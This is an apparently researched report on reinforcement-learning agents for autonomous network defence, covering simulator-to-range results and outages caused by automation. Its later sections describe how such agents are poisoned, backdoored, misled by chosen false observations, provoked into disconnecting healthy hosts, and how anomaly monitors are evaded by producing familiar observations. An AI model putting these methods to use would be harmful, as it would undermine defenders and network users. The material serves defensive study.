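The agent learns to block the ticket buyers, and more training reinforces that behaviour. Random labelling errors would do less damage than consistent ones, in which the detector mistakes a whole group of users for a botnet. If the detector mislabelled 10% of legitimate traffic and 10% of attack traffic in the original example, dropping 90% at B would still earn the higher reward, 0.63 against 0.33.

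Legitimate traffic from internet-connected devices can look like an attack. One of the signals that Jamshidi and colleagues give their agents is entropy, which measures how widely traffic is spread over different sources and destinations. It is 0 when all the traffic falls into one group and 1 when it is spread evenly over all the groups. Both a botnet and thousands of thermostats downloading the same update can push it towards 1. The agents therefore also receive other measurements, such as the number of requests to the controller and the variety of ports in use. These may help, but rewarding the agents for correct decisions still requires correctly labelled traffic.

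Finistrella and colleagues mention datasets of past attacks as a substitute for a live attacker. These datasets can also supply labels. Training on them avoids experiments on real users, but recorded traffic cannot show how attackers or customers would have reacted to the agent's decisions.

Akbari and colleagues instead put simulated users and attackers on the training network. The reward combines the users' reports of how well their connections work with the attackers' reports of how far they got. An operator could keep some of the simulated users running on a live network to provide a small amount of traffic known to be legitimate. The agent would then learn to protect customers who behave like the simulated users, but might still cut off the rest. Akbari and colleagues tested their system against a stealthy intruder rather than a flood, so it is unclear how well this would work against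 DDoS attacks.

A defender can also test suspicious senders, for example with a small puzzle that a web browser solves automatically and a crude flooding program ignores. The results provide new labels during the attack, but these labels are imperfect because a better-written bot can solve the puzzle and a legitimate user's old device may fail it.

### Comparison with rule-based filters

Operators already limit floods without reinforcement learning. According to Malialis and Kudenko, some use techniques similar to router throttling. The survey *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) describes more recent systems that run inside network switches. HashPipe finds the largest traffic flows without sending data to a separate machine. Jaqen detects and limits many kinds of high-volume attack within an internet provider's network, and Poseidon gives operators a language for writing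 their own defence policies. Because the filtering happens in the switch, the complaint that rules add delay does not apply to all rules.

Some attacks also have features that a rule can identify almost perfectly. In a DNS amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to the servers that look up internet addresses and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the victim receives a flood of large replies. A filter that keeps a record of the victim's own requests can drop replies that don't match them. A learning agent adds little here. It is more useful against a flood of ordinary web requests, where no single feature identifies the attacker, but reliable labels are hardest to get for those attacks.

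Rules can also fail. In July 2024, an error in Microsoft's own defences made an attack on its Azure cloud worse. But when a rule blocks a customer, an engineer can at least read that rule.

Heseding's *Reinforcement Learning-Controlled Mitigation of Volumetric DDoS Attacks* combines reinforcement learning with ordinary filtering rules. The rules filter traffic from fast switch memory, and a deep Q-network adapts the choice of rules. That memory has limited space. Blocking 200 attacking machines individually takes 200 rules. If the machines are spread over four subnets, blocking the subnets takes only four rules but also blocks every legitimate user in them. The best compromise changes with the attack, so the agent has something useful to learn. It still needs an estimate of how many legitimate users each broad rule would cut off.

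## From the simulator to a real network

Most researchers test a defence agent only in the simulator where it trained. The simulation gap is the performance the agent loses when it moves to a real network. Hicks and colleagues attribute this loss to two causes. The virtualisation gap is whatever the simulator gets wrong about machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from how the agent is connected to the network, including what it observes, what each action does and how the designer divides continuous activity into steps. Better virtual machines narrow only the virtualisation gap. An agent trained on real operating systems could still fail on a live network if its training observations listed every compromised host, because no sensor on a live network can provide that list.

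Direct measurements of the gap are rare. *FOE-Dreamer* cites one from CybORG's developers, whose simulator-trained policies succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. In a UK defence programme, researchers moved an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a test network of virtual machines and physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, the transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering.

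### Small changes inside the simulator

A policy can fail without leaving the simulator. McFadden and colleagues trained agents in MiniCAGE and then changed either the order of moves or the attacker. A perfect score is 0. These are the results for the order of moves:

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
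| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The policy trained with the defender moving first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. McFadden and colleagues do not explain the drop, but such a policy may rely on the Remove action, which comes too late if the attacker moves first and gains full control of the host. Real networks have no turns, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by training the policy on the correct order.

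Changing the attacker did even more damage:

| Attacker in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line (direct) | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander (wandering) | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The policy trained on B-line scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. Meander was a harder opponent in these tests, since even the policy trained on it scored only −61.0. This difference in difficulty accounts for about half of the 85-point drop, and not having trained against Meander probably accounts for the rest.

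McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers published from 2018 to 2025, looking for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. The review's percentages imply an average of about three if only fully present pitfalls are counted. About 41% of the papers used an oversimplified environment to some degree, and 55% did not fully deal with changing conditions, most often because they assumed the other side's behaviour was fixed.

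Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence. The others cover subjects such as disguising malware and testing websites, and the review does not break the pitfalls down by subject. It also excludes systems with several learning agents, which rules out most research on CAGE 4. The review is good evidence of poor habits in the wider field, but it cannot show whether research on network defence is better or worse than average.

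### A test on 37 machines

The largest test of this kind of agent outside a simulator came from KTH in September 2026. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* used Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. A cyber range is a network of real operating systems on virtual machines, built for exercises and tests. This one had 37 machines and imitated the network of an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Simulated office staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other people's machines.

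An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours in each episode. In its "guided" mode, Lore ignored machines that weren't on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" mode, it chose targets more randomly and could use more kinds of attack.

Every 30 seconds, software translated new alerts into suspected attack steps, and the defender could respond by either shutting a machine down or blocking its traffic to and from other subnets. Neither defenders nor users could reverse these actions, so a mistake lasted until the end of the episode.

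The researchers compared four automated defenders. Two were policies trained for two million steps in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false alarms and missed attacks. The third was a hand-written rule that acted against any machine with a suspected attack step, and the fourth did nothing. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job using an alert dashboard and a simple web form. There were 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender.

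The learned policies represent the network as a set of facts about machines and their connections, so they can handle a network of any size. In some episodes, the researchers removed one or more of three machines before the attack began. This made no significant difference to any defender's score. The result is encouraging, although none of the three machines was a target for the guided attacker.

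The score depends on ratings from 1 to 5 for each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, a machine under the attacker's control subtracts its confidentiality and integrity ratings. Shutting it down subtracts its availability rating, and blocking it subtracts half of that. For an office computer, the penalties are 7 for a compromise, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for a block. These are the average scores with simulated staff present:

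| Defender | Exploratory: total | Exploratory: attack damage | Exploratory: cost of defence | Guided: total | Guided: attack damage | Guided: cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −2,875 | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,956 | −2,141 | −815 |
| Policy trained with false alarms | −8,597 | −3,032 | −5,565 | −5,812 | −1,655 | −4,157 |
| Policy trained with perfect alerts | −14,270 | −1,815 | −12,456 | −13,205 | −1,435 | −11,770 |
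| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −2,050 | −10,107 | −9,525 | −1,479 | −8,046 |
| Doing nothing | −10,875 | −10,875 | 0 | −2,883 | −2,883 | 0 |

Against the exploratory attacker, the policy trained with false alarms was the best automated defender, but it lost about three times as many points as the humans. Its lead of 2,278 points over doing nothing could also be due to chance. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745, and if the episodes were evenly spread, each combination of conditions had only seven or eight, so the standard error of its average is about 1,700 points.

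Doing nothing beat every automated agent against the guided attacker, even in the episodes without simulated staff. In those episodes, doing nothing scored −2,904 and the best learned policy scored −3,214.

### False alarms and the price of a shutdown

All the active defenders reduced the attack damage. The automated ones lost most of their points by disrupting machines, largely because of false alarms. With staff present, the monitoring system wrongly reported each possible attack step 3.3% of the time. Without staff the rate was still 1.7%, because Windows Defender and the mail server also set off alerts. Such a network has hundreds of possible attack steps, so an agent that acts on every alert will soon shut down much of the office.

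Adding staff roughly doubled the rule's losses against the guided attacker, from 4,721 to 9,525 points. The policy trained with perfect alerts did about as badly. Attack damage also rose for both, perhaps because they could take only one action at a time and Lore kept working while they dealt with false alarms.

Staff made less difference against the exploratory attacker, whose own scans set off many alerts on the office computers. It scanned from a machine the defenders could not control, so they could stop the scans only by cutting off the office computers.

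The humans did better because they used defensive actions more sparingly. Against the guided attacker, they allowed more attack damage than any of the three active automated defenders, but lost far fewer points through defensive actions. Five subjects, three facing the guided attacker and two the exploratory one, are too few to measure the humans' lead precisely. But their individual scores ranged from −2,372 to −3,497, and even the worst was well above the best learned policy's average against either attacker.

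The success of doing nothing also depends on the chosen penalties. The score falls by 7 points for each step that the attacker controls the payroll server, and by 10 points when the defender wrongly shuts down two office computers. An organisation that cared more about stolen salary records than about a lost afternoon's work would set different penalties, and doing nothing would then look much worse. The penalty for a compromise also grows with its duration, which suits a disrupted service better than a theft, because an expelled attacker still has the copied files.

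### Differences between the simulator and the range

The policies had looked better in training. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, describe the simulator and give results for the same four automated defenders. With 1% false alarms and missed attacks, all three active defenders lost about a quarter fewer points than doing nothing. The episodes were longer than on the range, so only the rankings are comparable:

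| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with false alarms | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| Policy trained with perfect alerts | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Hand-written rule | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| Doing nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |

With perfect alerts, the hand-written rule had a better average score than any learned policy. When the alerts contained errors, the best learned policy lost only 2% fewer points than the rule. A simulator study without false alarms therefore tests agents in the conditions where learning is least necessary.

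The range differed from the simulator in several ways that made active defence less worthwhile. False alarms were more than three times as common as in training and were concentrated on the office computers, whereas the simulator spread them evenly. One type of attack step, a connection to another subnet, was never detected.

The machine where Lore started had been left without monitoring software by mistake, and nobody noticed until the tests were over. The defenders could not observe or isolate that machine, although in the simulator they could shut the attacker out completely.

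Other problems came to light during the experiments:

- The first version of the blocking action also stopped the machine's sensors from sending alerts, so the agent lost sight of any machine it blocked.
- The simulated staff switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down, until the researchers took this ability away.
- Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the software recorded them as successful.
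- A fault left Lore almost inactive for several rounds. The researchers credited the defenders until they ran the do-nothing defender and it scored very well.

Most of these are ordinary engineering faults that a simulator's author would probably not think to include. The fault in Lore is a good reason to test a do-nothing defender in every such experiment, since without one the researchers might have published the result as a success.

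### Adding noise and varying the attacker

The simplest remedy is to train the agent with the errors it will meet later. On the range, training with false alarms cut total losses by 40% against the exploratory attacker and 56% against the guided one. The resulting policy waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the policy trained with perfect alerts, but it allowed the exploratory attacker to do about two-thirds more damage.

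The KTH team apparently trained only one policy of each kind, so part of the difference may be luck. McFadden and colleagues found that two-thirds of the papers they reviewed gave too little attention to variation between training runs. Training with the range's real error rates might also improve the policy. Nyberg and colleagues suggest varying these rates by type of machine.

Hicks and colleagues recommend varying the attacker as well, including by using attackers that change strategy or learn. Variety in training can make a policy less fragile, but it also makes the task harder to learn. In the MiniCAGE tests, the policy trained on both attackers had a worst result of −79.2, compared with −104.1 for the B-line specialist. Against a mixture of the two attackers, however, it scored −60.2 and the specialist −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Policies trained with random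 turn order scored −24.6 when tested in random order, worse than the −18.3 of policies that had always trained with the attacker first.

A defender's performance depends partly on which attackers it trained against. The KTH policies trained against three attackers that searched the network without preferring easy routes. When Nyberg and colleagues tested them in the simulator against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, every defender's score dropped significantly. The learned attacker moved faster and favoured exploiting software vulnerabilities, which set off fewer alerts.

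### Switching policies during an attack

An agent can also keep several specialised policies and switch between them. The winner of CAGE 2 chose a policy after identifying the attacker in the first few steps, but did not change it afterwards. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, tested this agent against an attacker that switches from Meander to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. A real intruder might similarly explore quietly before heading for the target.

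Their alternative uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the software works through at every step. In one check, a small neural network uses the last five observations to test whether the attacker's strategy has changed, and the tree then selects the policy trained for that strategy. Another branch carries out the chosen type of action, such as placing a decoy or restoring a host. An engineer can see which branch is active and when the agent changes policy, though the policies themselves remain opaque.

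Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the original winner averaged −32.03 and the switching agent −19.56. An agent told exactly when the attacker changed strategy scored −17.84, so the learned switch achieved almost 90% of the possible gain. Against attackers that never changed strategy, the switching agent did slightly worse than the original.

The switch was trained on labelled examples of only two strategies, so it would assign one of those two labels even to an unfamiliar attacker. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a later version of the tree that also checks whether conditions still resemble those in training. The agent could use this check to detect that neither policy is suitable, but the check does not provide a better one.

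### Retraining against new attacks

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) give the attacker two new abilities and retrain the defender to cope with them. One floods a host with traffic to distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. Nobody had written a good strategy for using these abilities, so the researchers trained an attacker to find one. This time the behaviour tree rewards the attacker for each stage of progress, such as moving from the user subnet to the enterprise subnet, instead of choosing policies.

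The learned attacker exposed weaknesses in the winning CAGE 2 defender even without new abilities. It disrupted the critical server in 66% of steps, while the two scripted attackers never did. An attacker trained with CAGE 2's own reward disrupted it in only 3% of steps, so a defender that withstands a learned attacker may have faced a poorly trained one.

The researchers then retrained a version of KEEP, one of the leading CAGE 4 defenders, against the learned attacker and both scripted ones. The table shows its average score against the learned attacker, with the share of steps in which the server was out of action in brackets:

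| New abilities | KEEP before retraining | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

Retraining with both new abilities made KEEP slightly worse against the old attackers. Its score fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander, a small loss compared with the improvement.

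However, KEEP's final test used the same learned attacker it had trained against. The researchers did not train a fresh attacker against the new KEEP, and such an attacker might have found another weakness. They also knew in advance what the new abilities were. A company would first have to discover a new technique, add it to the simulator and train an attacker to use it, and intruders could exploit it in the meantime.

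### Learning on the network itself

An agent that trains on the network it will defend needs no simulator, but every practice step takes real time. *FOE-Dreamer*, published in November 2026, reduces the number of steps required. Its agent trained for three days on eight copies of an eight-host network with real software and simulated users. The agent acted every five seconds and each episode lasted about eight minutes, so it could have completed at most about 4,000 episodes, or 400,000 steps. McFadden and colleagues trained their MiniCAGE agents for 2.5 million steps.

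The agent trains mostly in a learned model of the network, which keeps the effects of the agent's actions largely separate from those of ordinary users' actions. Otherwise, if an employee logged in just as the agent isolated a host, the agent might attribute alerts caused by the login to the isolation. Another part of the system predicts the attacker's next move.

The tests used two scripted attackers. The cautious one leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, while the opportunistic one tolerates suspicious signs if the target is valuable. These are the average scores:

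| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | −48 | −38 |
| Without separating user activity | −62 | −48 |
| Without that or the attacker prediction | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow (a refinement of DQN) | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| Doing nothing | −178 | −285 |

With the same training time and computing power, the full system's losses were roughly half of Rainbow's. But the comparison is not quite equal, because the full system also learned during training from a record of the attacker's true actions and targets, which Rainbow did not use. The finished agent does not need this record, but an operator training it on a live network could not obtain one for a real intruder. The version without attacker prediction is a fairer comparison, and it still beat Rainbow by 24 points against the cautious attacker and 18 against the opportunistic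 one.

Training on working machines exposed the agent to details that most simulators leave out, such as how long each action takes. Isolating a host took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six, so the agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. However, when it could not tell which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting hosts, which interrupted users for no benefit.

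The simulation gap is smaller here but still exists, because the users and attackers were scripts and the agent was tested only against the two attackers it had trained against. Training on a company's own network would remove the gap, but the company would have to let an untrained agent isolate and reboot its machines for days. If the company used copies of its machines instead, as this experiment did, it would again need realistic imitations of its staff and attackers.

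## Attacks aimed at the defence agent

Training on a live network also lets an intruder influence what the agent learns. If the agent finished its training in a simulator, an intruder can still set off or suppress the alerts the agent acts on, or study its policy for weaknesses. Such attacks can succeed even if the agent's code has no bugs.

### Poisoned training

Han and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate poisoned training in network defence. They used the two agents that had saved 21 and 20 of 32 nodes under normal conditions, assumed that the agents kept training while in use, and tried two ways of corrupting that training.

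In one attack, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the agent's rewards, choosing those that would increase its training error the most. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions.

False observations did far more damage, and the agents saved only 3.3 and 4.9 nodes on average. At every step, the attacker made one healthy node look compromised and one compromised node look healthy, using the agent's value estimates to pick them. Suppose the agent's best next action has an estimated value of 0.8. If a false report about node B lowers the estimate to 0.6 and one about node C lowers it to 0.3, the attacker chooses C. The agent then tends to take a worse action and learns from false information about the network.

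That attacker could read the agent's neural network and falsify the state of any node. Han and colleagues then tested attackers without these advantages. When the attacker could falsify only four particular nodes, the agents did better but still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. An attacker with no access to the agent trained a substitute and used its estimates instead, which worked almost as well, even when the substitute used a different learning algorithm. Falsifying node states only in the first three steps of each episode was also effective.

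In the 100-node follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, the attacker knew only 34 or 51 of the nodes and trained its substitute on that part of the network. The attack still worked, and was generally stronger when the attacker knew more nodes. Random false reports were not effective, so an agent that copes with ordinary false alarms may still be vulnerable to those chosen by an attacker.

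The first countermeasure raised positive rewards by 5% when the agent had chosen the action deliberately, to encourage it to keep taking actions that the attacker was trying to discourage. This helped on the 32-node network but did not work well on the larger one. The follow-up therefore introduced "inversion", which runs the attacker's search backwards. For each observation, the defender tries changing the reported state of every node and keeps the changes that most increase the value of the best-looking action.

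Under the strongest attack, the attacker compromised the critical server in almost 100% of runs without inversion, but in less than 30% on average with it. Inversion worked even when the defender guessed the number of false reports wrongly, and it rarely did harm when there was no attack. But checking every node slows training considerably. The method also starts from the action that looks best in the falsified observation, so if the attacker has already made the wrong action look best, inversion could reinforce the mistake.

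An operator can prevent this kind of poisoning by freezing the policy before deployment, but then the agent cannot adapt to new attacks. Freezing also does not remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) shows how a training opponent can plant one with no more access than a harmless opponent has. A company that trained its defence agent against an attacker from an outside supplier would be taking this risk. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished policy in minutes, without access to the training data. Both papers deal with reinforcement learning in general, but they suggest that a company would have to check where its training data, training opponents and policy files came from.

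### False observations at run time

A frozen policy still acts on its latest observation, so false observations can mislead it. In CAGE 2, changing two bits of the observation from 11 to 00 makes a fully compromised host look clean. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), false observations are among the most studied attacks on learning agents, and they often transfer from one algorithm to another.

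*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "highly impractical" for an attacker to monitor and overwrite what an agent observes. That is reasonable for a robot whose camera is wired to its own computer, but less convincing for network defence, where some observations come from machines the attacker may control. An intruder with full control of a host can switch off its sensor or feed it false records. Making a healthy host look compromised can be even easier, since scanning it may be enough to raise an alert.

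*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested small false changes to the observations of agents in a power system. On its measure of harm, a PPO agent that chose from a fixed list of actions scored 0.025, and one that could choose any value in a continuous range scored 0.104. Most network defence agents choose from a list, which may make them harder to mislead with small changes, but one wrong choice can disconnect a server.

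### Exploiting predictable behaviour

An attacker can also defeat a policy without falsifying anything. When King and colleagues slowed down the two standard attackers, the winner of CAGE 2 chose the wrong one of its policies and did much worse.

A more systematic approach is to train an attacker against a particular defender. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter language model to propose attack strategies. A second model turned each strategy into a program, which ran against a fixed defender in a simulator. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model according to the result. The table shows the defenders' average scores. The first four rows are from CAGE 4 and the last is from Cyberwheel, where scores can be positive.

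| Defender | Standard attacker | Attacker trained with PPO | Language model before training | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based policy | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, first version | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| Team of ordinary PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel PPO agent | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

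The four CAGE 4 defenders lost between 2.4 and 10.3 times as many points to the trained language model as to the standard attacker. Much of this difference may arise because the trained model is a more destructive attacker, rather than because it exploits weaknesses peculiar to each defender. It learned to concentrate on hosts it already controlled, whereas the standard attacker gives all hosts equal priority. The hand-written attacker of Rice and colleagues, which had no training, also keeps returning to hosts it holds. It took H-MARL Expert to −843, almost the same as the −850 in the table.

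The Cyberwheel result is also less dramatic than the 99% fall in reward suggests. The reward reflects the defender's success with decoys, and the attacker learned to abandon hosts after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. The fall does not measure how much damage the attacker did to real hosts. The ordinary PPO attacker pushed the reward even lower.

Language models are weaker attackers when they have to choose every move. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters against H-MARL Expert. On their own, the models could not sustain an attack through several stages, so the researchers had a policy trained by reinforcement learning choose the moves while the language model set the goals. Writing a complete program in advance, as in *Trident*, may avoid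 this problem. The models in both studies are small or fairly old, so stronger ones could probably do more.

### Provoked overreaction

An attacker may be able to disrupt a network without breaking into most of it, by making the defence agent disconnect healthy hosts. The agent in the earlier Bayes' theorem example isolates a host after two independent alerts, so an attacker who can set off two such alerts on each of ten healthy hosts can make the agent cause ten outages. This works because the agent's calculation, although arithmetically correct, assumes that false alarms happen by accident.

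The attacker's scans on KTH's cyber range had this effect by accident, but an attacker who intended it could target the machines whose loss would do the most damage.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a system to prevent this. They consider an attacker who adds, delays or replays records so that harmless activity looks like data theft. Their system works in four steps:

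1. It learns from past records which events cause which others. Heavy traffic with no program running that could have produced it, for example, does not fit the causal model.
2. It uses this model to limit the order of actions. The agent cannot go straight from a first alert to containment without gathering the required evidence.
3. Two policies assess the permitted actions. One earns reward mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing unjustified disruption.
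4. If the policies disagree too much, or a score for the quality of the evidence and explanation is too low, a person decides.

The researchers tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from internet-connected devices recorded in a laboratory. The system caught 96.1% of the attacks and wrongly treated 1.8% of harmless samples as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. The false-alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal model and to 21.2% without the cautious policy.

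These results are weaker evidence against provoked overreaction than they appear. The test measured how well the system classified recorded traffic, which does not change when an agent isolates a machine. One figure's caption mentions manipulated records, but the researchers do not report adding any when they describe the experiment. The three competitors were also detectors, not response agents. The system without its causal model did far worse than any of them, so the 59.4% is better evidence of how much this design depends on that model than of how other agents would do without one.

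Judging by the reported error rates, the test data also contained about six attacks for every harmless sample, which helps explain why 99.7% of the system's alarms were genuine. If only 1% of samples were attacks, about 35% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with about 10% for the best of the three competitors.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what manipulation can do:

false-alarm rate with manipulation ≤ ordinary false-alarm rate + d

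Here d is the total variation distance, the most that the manipulation can change the probability of any event in the harmless records. If d is 0.05, a rate of 1.8% can rise to at most 6.8%. The result holds for any fixed decision rule, so it is not a strength of this system in particular. It also offers little protection if the attacker can change the records a lot.

Handing difficult cases to human analysts gives attackers another opening. An attacker could deliberately produce ambiguous evidence so that analysts receive more cases than they can handle and the real intrusion waits in the queue. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases, limiting how many each analyst receives, and putting the most serious first. This protects the analysts' time but delays the cases that look less serious, where a careful attacker would try to hide.

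### Theft of defenders and attackers

The attackers in *Trident* practised against the same policies they later faced. A real intruder could do this with a stolen copy of the agent. CSET warns that agents stored on the machines they defend will probably be easy to steal and analyse. They are also easy to copy. At four bytes per parameter, all the neural networks of the CAGE 2 winner would fit into about 84 kilobytes.

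An operator could instead keep the agent in a separate data centre, where it would be harder to steal, but an attacker could still interfere with the messages between the agent and the network. If the attacker cuts the connection, the agent receives no alerts and cannot isolate anything. A simple backup policy on each machine would provide some protection, though an intruder could steal that as well. Keeping the agent secret has limited value anyway, because Han and colleagues' attackers did almost as well with substitutes they had trained themselves.

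Research on defence can also produce attack agents that would be dangerous if they leaked. CSET says that all the major training simulators can be used to build them, and that it is unclear whether strong defenders can be trained without them. It recommends deleting or securing trained attackers, and looking for ways to limit their abilities without weakening the defenders.

Masukawa and colleagues released their code and more than 13,000 recorded simulated attacks. They argue that adversaries could develop such methods anyway and that defenders need strong opponents to train against. The immediate danger seems small, because the attack programs use a simulator's commands, and a single command can stand for an entire break-in. But the researchers acknowledge that the risk will grow as simulators become more realistic, and defence agents need that realism to work on real networks.

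### How much the defences cover

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. Retraining KEEP against a learned attacker removed most of its losses to that attacker, as described earlier. Training with false alarms may help even against attackers that were absent from training. When Nyberg and colleagues tested their four defenders against a learned attacker, the policy trained with false alarms had the best average score. But an attacker can also train against the improved policy. Masukawa and colleagues suggest improving attackers and defenders in turn, though this would still cover only the kinds of attack in the simulator.

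Another defence is to detect observations unlike those in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) recorded 10,000 episodes of CAGE 2 against each standard attacker, or a million steps per attacker. At each new step, their monitor looks up the previous observation and the agent's action in these recordings and checks whether the new observation ever followed them. When an attacker switched from Meander to B-line, the monitor detected the change at the next step.

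The monitor could not usefully distinguish rare steps from common ones, however. These are the numbers of normal episodes, out of 1,000, in which it flagged at least one step:

| What the monitor flags | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| Only steps never seen in training | 15 | 1 |
| Steps with a probability below 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 782 |
| Steps with a probability below 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

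Samaddar and colleagues flagged only steps that had never occurred in training. An attacker can avoid detection by producing familiar observations, and the power-system study found that carefully limited false observations were statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Its test of the changes between successive observations suggested that they might still be detectable, but the defender would need a very good model of normal behaviour.

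A further risk is that the agent automatically restores a host whenever the monitor flags a step there. This worked well in the simulator, where it left at most two unfamiliar steps per episode after a switch between known attackers. On a real network, an attacker able to produce unfamiliar observations at will could trigger restores that interrupt one server after another. Asking a person first would avoid this but slow the response. A cap on how many hosts the agent may restore would at least limit the damage.

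Using several independent sensors makes it harder for an attacker to cause false alarms or hide an intrusion. If the agent acts when any one of three sensors raises an alert, the attacker can provoke it by triggering one sensor, and if all three must raise an alert, the attacker can hide by silencing one. With a two-out-of-three rule, the attacker has to tamper with two sensors for either purpose. If the attacker has an independent 20% chance of fooling each sensor, the probability of fooling at least two is about 10%.

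That independence is hard to achieve. Three programs on the same host are not independent once an intruder fully controls it, so at least some of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a network switch. Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one source of records remains trustworthy and that the attacker cannot tamper with the agent itself. Even then, the agent may be unable to identify which source is trustworthy. Independent sensors also do not protect against an attacker who sends real scans to a healthy host, since every sensor may report them correctly.

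## The dangers of autonomous control and the limits placed on it

When a program only gives advice, a wrong recommendation wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but when it controls the network, the same mistake disconnects a machine, and the effects can spread. For example, isolating the server that checks passwords locks out everyone who depends on it, though the agent's reward may count this as one lost host. The people who could undo the mistake may be locked out too, since they often log in over the same network. A person who wrongly disconnects a server will probably hear complaints before disconnecting another, but an agent keeps applying the same policy at every step.

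Even a very accurate agent makes many mistakes when it makes decisions this often. KTH's cyber range had 37 hosts, and its defenders could act every 30 seconds for two hours. An agent that checked every host at every step would make 240 × 37 = 8,880 decisions. If it wrongly isolated a healthy host once in every thousand decisions, it would do so about nine times in those two hours. Running all day, it could average one mistake per day only if it was wrong about once in 107,000 decisions.

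The figure of nine assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often have a common cause. If a software update set off the same false alarm on every host, an agent that isolated one host per step would disconnect all 37 in under 19 minutes.

### Outages caused by automatic control

Ordinary automation has already caused failures of this kind. None of the following outages involved reinforcement learning.

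On 30 July 2024, a distributed denial-of-service attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud set off the company's automatic defences. Microsoft reported that an error in how it had implemented them amplified the attack instead of reducing it. Customers had trouble reaching some services between 11:45 and 19:43 UTC, although most of the disruption was over by about 14:00. The affected services included the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their systems, so some customers lost both a service and their usual tool for working around the problem.

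Amazon published a more detailed account of the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and AWS updates the entries automatically. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program put those plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, this went wrong in four steps:

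1. One of the three copies fell far behind while applying an old plan.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was the newest, but by now that was no longer true.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's entry lost all its addresses.

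The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes but took nearly two more hours to restore the addresses, and in the process had to repair internal tools the outage had broken.

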